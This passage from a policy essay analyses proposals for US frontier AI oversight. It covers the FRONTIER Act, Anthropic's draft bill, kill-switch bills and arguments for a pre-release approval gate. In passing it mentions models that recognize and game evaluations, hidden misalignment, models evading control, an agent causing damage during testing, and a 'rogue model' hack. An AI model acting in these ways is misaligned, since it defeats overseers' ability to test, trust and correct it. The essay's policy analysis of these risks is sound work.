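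Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organization performs. A hospital network might qualify because many patients depend on its computers. Publishing the criteria would take little effort, reveal nothing about the benchmark, and make favoritism harder. Conner imagines the government giving one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government could show that such a choice broke the rules.

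### Open models

The framework excludes models with published weights, although the order does not. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Excluding these models seems backward in terms of risk, because nobody can recall published weights, so they are the models for which a review before release is most valuable.

Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, argues in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework was never suited to the leading open models, because they come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba and a voluntary process works only on companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington. Any restrictions on Chinese models would come from rules on access and government purchasing, which officials are negotiating separately.

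The framework can't reach Chinese developers, but it also exempts American developers of open models. An American company could offer an open model for testing before publishing the weights as easily as it could a closed one. The likely motive for the exemption is competition, since a 30-day review would delay American open models but not Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the administration fears market dominance by a few closed AI companies more than Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, thinks the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

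The government can download and test any open model after its release without anyone's permission. It can use the results to warn hospitals to repair their systems, but the tests come too late to inform the decision to publish the weights. A short voluntary review of the most capable American open models before release would delay their developers by a few weeks at most, which seems justified because nobody can reverse the release.

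## Whether release should depend on government approval

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both found that officials could hold up a model even though no law required approval. Congress could replace this informal pressure with a statute, and would then have to decide what officials may do after receiving a developer's assessment.

### Four powers over an assessment

The weakest power officials could have is to receive the assessment. They might also be able to question it by demanding documents or ordering more tests. A stronger power lets them block a release if they can prove that the model is too dangerous. The strongest lets them withhold permission until the developer has shown that the model is safe enough.

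| Power | Who must prove what | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | The developer files its report and proves nothing. | The public, if officials notice a danger too late |
| Question | The developer must answer, but can release the model in the meantime. | Mostly the public, while officials wait for answers |
| Block | Officials must prove danger. | The public, while officials gather evidence |
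| Withhold permission | The developer must prove safety. | The developer and its customers, while officials decide |

The last two powers can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence. If 9 of 80 volunteers succeed with Model M, the true success rate could plausibly be above or below the 12% threshold. The release would then go ahead if officials had to prove danger, but wait if the developer had to prove safety.

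The effect of an approval rule also depends on what happens if the regulator makes no decision. Under the 1938 US drug law, a company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could normally start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for the agency's approval, so a slow review now delays sales instead of allowing them by default.

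The better default depends on what each mistake would cost. Let q be the probability that a model is seriously dangerous, L the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and B the cost to users of holding back a safe one during a review. If the review would catch every dangerous model, waiting is worthwhile when

**q × L > (1 − q) × B**

Suppose delaying a safe model for review would cost its users $50 million. If releasing a dangerous model would cause $100 million in harm, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above one in three. If the harm would be $10 billion, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, or about 1% if the review catches only half of dangerous models. Mandatory review therefore makes more sense for possible catastrophes than for ordinary misuse, even if the tests are imperfect.

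### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026 with Democrat Lori Trahan and four others. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places more duties on larger developers.

- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it by the time of release, much as in California.
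- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Department of Commerce.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also retain an independent verification organization, a private body that Commerce licenses.

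Registration resembles a license in that a large developer may not develop or deploy a frontier model without it, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse it on safety grounds. To register, the developer only has to pay a fee and file details such as its owners and contacts.

The verifiers have a harder job. They see unredacted records, cover internal use as well as releases, and report at least every six months on whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. That is an odd question to ask a safety tester, who may know a lot about cyberattacks but nothing about how much the model would help hospitals. A very useful model could also pass while exposing people to a risk they never agreed to.

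An unfavorable report does not stop a release. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on it. Commerce could write rules requiring corrective action. Even then, a developer could release a model just after one report and replace it before the next.

The Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, the same thresholds as in California's law. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is not expected within days, though a court might read it more narrowly.

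A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and requires only a preliminary determination. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it based on new findings. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Before a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges. After that, they can overturn the order only on limited grounds, such as arbitrariness. So the government has the burden of proof, but the burden is light, and the model can be offline while officials meet it.

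Model M would rarely qualify, since an attack on one hospital costs $50 million. But unlike California's law, the bill counts help with a "cyber weapon" even when people direct the attack, so an attack that spread through dozens of hospitals could be grounds for an order. The developer also could not defend Model M's answers by showing that a competitor's model gives out the same information, because the bill exempts only information available from a source other than a foundation model.

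The emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials cited such a risk to justify an informal request like the one OpenAI received in June, the developer could go to court.

### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill would cover models above 10^25 operations and require outside evaluations every 180 days. A federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the risk justifying a suspension would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet the same thresholds for death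 and damage as in the FRONTIER Act, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control.

Both bills set an initial period of 45 days, but the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and justify the order afterward, while Anthropic's draft requires Commerce to persuade a court before it can block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not direct the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

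The evaluators would register with Commerce but not need a license. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic had reason to want a court involved, since the Commerce Department had applied export controls to its models in June. But a court could protect the company by reviewing an order promptly after officials issue it. If officials had to obtain a judgment first, a dangerous model would stay in use during the case.

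The draft is also narrower than Anthropic's June proposal. *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to block or deter the deployment of models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", without the word "imminent". Quartz (2026) reported that the June proposal also listed AI-accelerated AI development as a catastrophic risk, but the grounds for blocking that Politico described do not include it.

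Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise part of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published principles for legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

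### The other proposals, and state law

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 (S. 2938) that would create a federal program to evaluate advanced AI. Developers could not deploy a covered system unless they took part and gave officials the information they requested. Officials could use this power to question a developer's risk assessment, but a developer that cooperated would not have to pass a test before deployment.

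Under Senator Maria Cantwell's October 7 framework, NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would test the models continuously. The framework has no bill text, and a committee aide told Roll Call that the enforcement mechanism was still to be worked out (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). If the final bill bars models that fail NIST's standards, it could amount to a government approval requirement.

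"Kill switch" can mean two things. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want companies to build a switch that a person can use. Neither guarantees a shutdown, since people may be unwilling to use the switch and the developer may be unable to carry out a government order.

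| Proposal | Strongest power | Status | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Block, by emergency order | In two House committees since July 23, 2026 | Overrides state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Question | Introduced; sponsors pressed for a vote in September | No clause overriding state law |
| Cantwell framework | Question, perhaps more | Principles only | Open |
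| House "kill switch" bill | Block | Unveiled in July | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | Block, through a court | Under revision; not introduced | Overrides similar state rules and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the FRONTIER Act targets. Under the act, states could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI, but they could not require approval before release. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the bill's June predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would have broadly overridden state laws.

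If Congress takes this authority from the states, federal officials need to be able to keep up with the technology. The FRONTIER Act lets them update the rules for frameworks and verifiers, while Anthropic's draft does not let Commerce set standards for evaluators. However, the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress will have to pass another law to cover them.

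Quick passage is unlikely. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September against smothering innovation, and most Senate bills need 60 votes. Bills that this Congress does not pass before it ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The argument for approval

None of the American bills clearly uses the fourth power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how it might work as a "release gate". Regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorize a high-risk model. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, regulators could require more testing, stronger safeguards or further training. The argument for such a gate has four premises.

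#### Some releases cause harm that nobody can undo

A skeptic can reply that officials can wait for evidence of harm, because developers usually keep the weights and can withdraw a model within hours, which makes most mistakes reversible. This argument holds for a model that writes misleading advertisements, but not for one whose weights are published or one that has already taught someone to make a virus, because withdrawing the model wouldn't remove the copies or the knowledge people already have.

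The premise therefore supports approval for some models, not all. It also gives a reason to intervene before release, since a model can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually approve large training runs in advance, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover development and internal use.

#### An assessment can detect the danger beforehand

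This premise is weaker. Testers may fail to elicit a dangerous capability that a model has, and a model may behave well because it recognizes the test. If developers must prove safety with such tests, a strict regulator will approve almost nothing and a lenient one will officially endorse dangerous models.

Supporters can answer that a review does not have to catch every dangerous model. In the earlier example, catching half was enough if the possible harm was large. They can add that uncertainty is a poor reason to let the developer proceed when a mistake could kill thousands. But the review would still have to catch a fair share of dangerous models, which is plausible for weapons skills because experts can test for them directly. For hidden misalignment, nobody knows what share a review would catch, and approval could make customers less careful.

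#### Developers' incentives bias their judgment

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Amodei concedes that commercial incentives can worsen the risks by causing a race to the bottom. But a developer also has a reputation to lose, and Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November though no law required it.

That pause shows only that a company can sometimes resist the pressure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Even a sincere executive may read an ambiguous test result more favorably when billions of dollars depend on it. This premise is the best supported of the four, but it establishes only that someone else should check the decision.

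#### An outside body can judge well enough and in time

Officials have their own biases, which may make them too cautious. Drug regulators face public blame for approving a harmful medicine but less for delaying a good one, because patients who die waiting rarely know that they could have had it. An administration could also use approval to punish a company it dislikes, and the June events give developers reason to fear that.

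Published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal would limit these problems. The lack of skilled reviewers is harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposed federal framework for listing obligations, including severe-risk evaluations, without stating their prerequisites. A law requiring approval would have the same problem, because Congress could pass it quickly but developing valid tests and an experienced staff would take years.

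Together, these premises support requiring government approval for a narrow class of releases, such as publishing the weights of a model that might replace a rare weapons expert, but not for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For most of those models, power to suspend a release quickly, subject to prompt court review, would do more good with fewer drawbacks until the tests improve.

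### Comparisons with other industries

Drug approval offers one way to divide the work, in which companies pay for the trials and an agency judges the results. It relies on the drug staying the same after approval, and on outcomes such as deaths or blood pressure that doctors can measure in patients like those who will take it. There is no comparable measure for misuse of a language model, because the misusers of most concern are looking for uses that the testers missed.

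The other difficulty is that a review could take longer than the time between model releases. A standard FDA review takes about ten months, after years of trials. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Even a 90-day review of Mythos 5.1 that started on its release date would have ended after Mythos 5.2 came out.

Certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years, but regulators have a faster procedure for new versions of approved designs. That procedure failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators approved it as a new version of an older aircraft and left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. The plane's new flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. An AI regulator would need a similar procedure for small updates, but someone other than the developer should decide which updates qualify.

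Nuclear regulators act before an operator builds or runs a reactor, because a reactor can be dangerous before it sells any electricity. An AI model can likewise be dangerous while its developer is only using it internally. Belfield also compares approval before training with the permission researchers need for high-risk biological experiments. But engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behavior from its design, while a developer cannot test a model's abilities before training it. Nuclear reviews are also slow. The US regulator took nearly four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

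The most useful practice to borrow is probably approving a range of capabilities instead of a single product. Model M's developer might get permission to release, with specified safeguards, models with success rates of up to 12% at the bottleneck. The developer could then release a later model within that range as soon as an outside tester confirmed its score, but would need a new decision for a model above it.

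### Alternatives to approval

Liability lets a developer release a model without waiting for approval, but makes it pay if the model causes harm. A company that privately doubts its filter therefore has a financial reason to fix it. Liability could work for Model M if a hospital can prove that the model caused an attack. It works poorly for catastrophes, because a company with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, whether its model does $100 billion in damage or $1 trillion. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers can pay only so much too.

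Licensed verifiers offer outside judgment without giving the government a veto over release. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a statute. But if developers choose their verifiers, the verifiers may also compete by being lenient, as the agencies that rated mortgage securities did before the 2008 financial crisis.

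The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately safeguarded. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury, so a careless verifier could lose its license without having to compensate victims. Congress could make verifiers liable for gross negligence while keeping enough protection that qualified firms still enter the market.

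Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on society's defenses. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect people and organizations to determine how fast its effects arrive. They want institutions to reform, and they consider resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks. For Model M, that would mean hospitals with secure software, reliable backups and a way to treat patients when the computers fail.

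Resilience has a large advantage over approval because it works against every attacker, including one who uses a Chinese open model that no American regulator can stop. It also does not depend on anyone predicting which model will be dangerous. But if organizations change slowly, hospitals will be slow to improve their defenses, while a gang can use a new model the day it comes out. A limited release that gives hospitals Model M first can give them time to repair their systems before the gangs get it.
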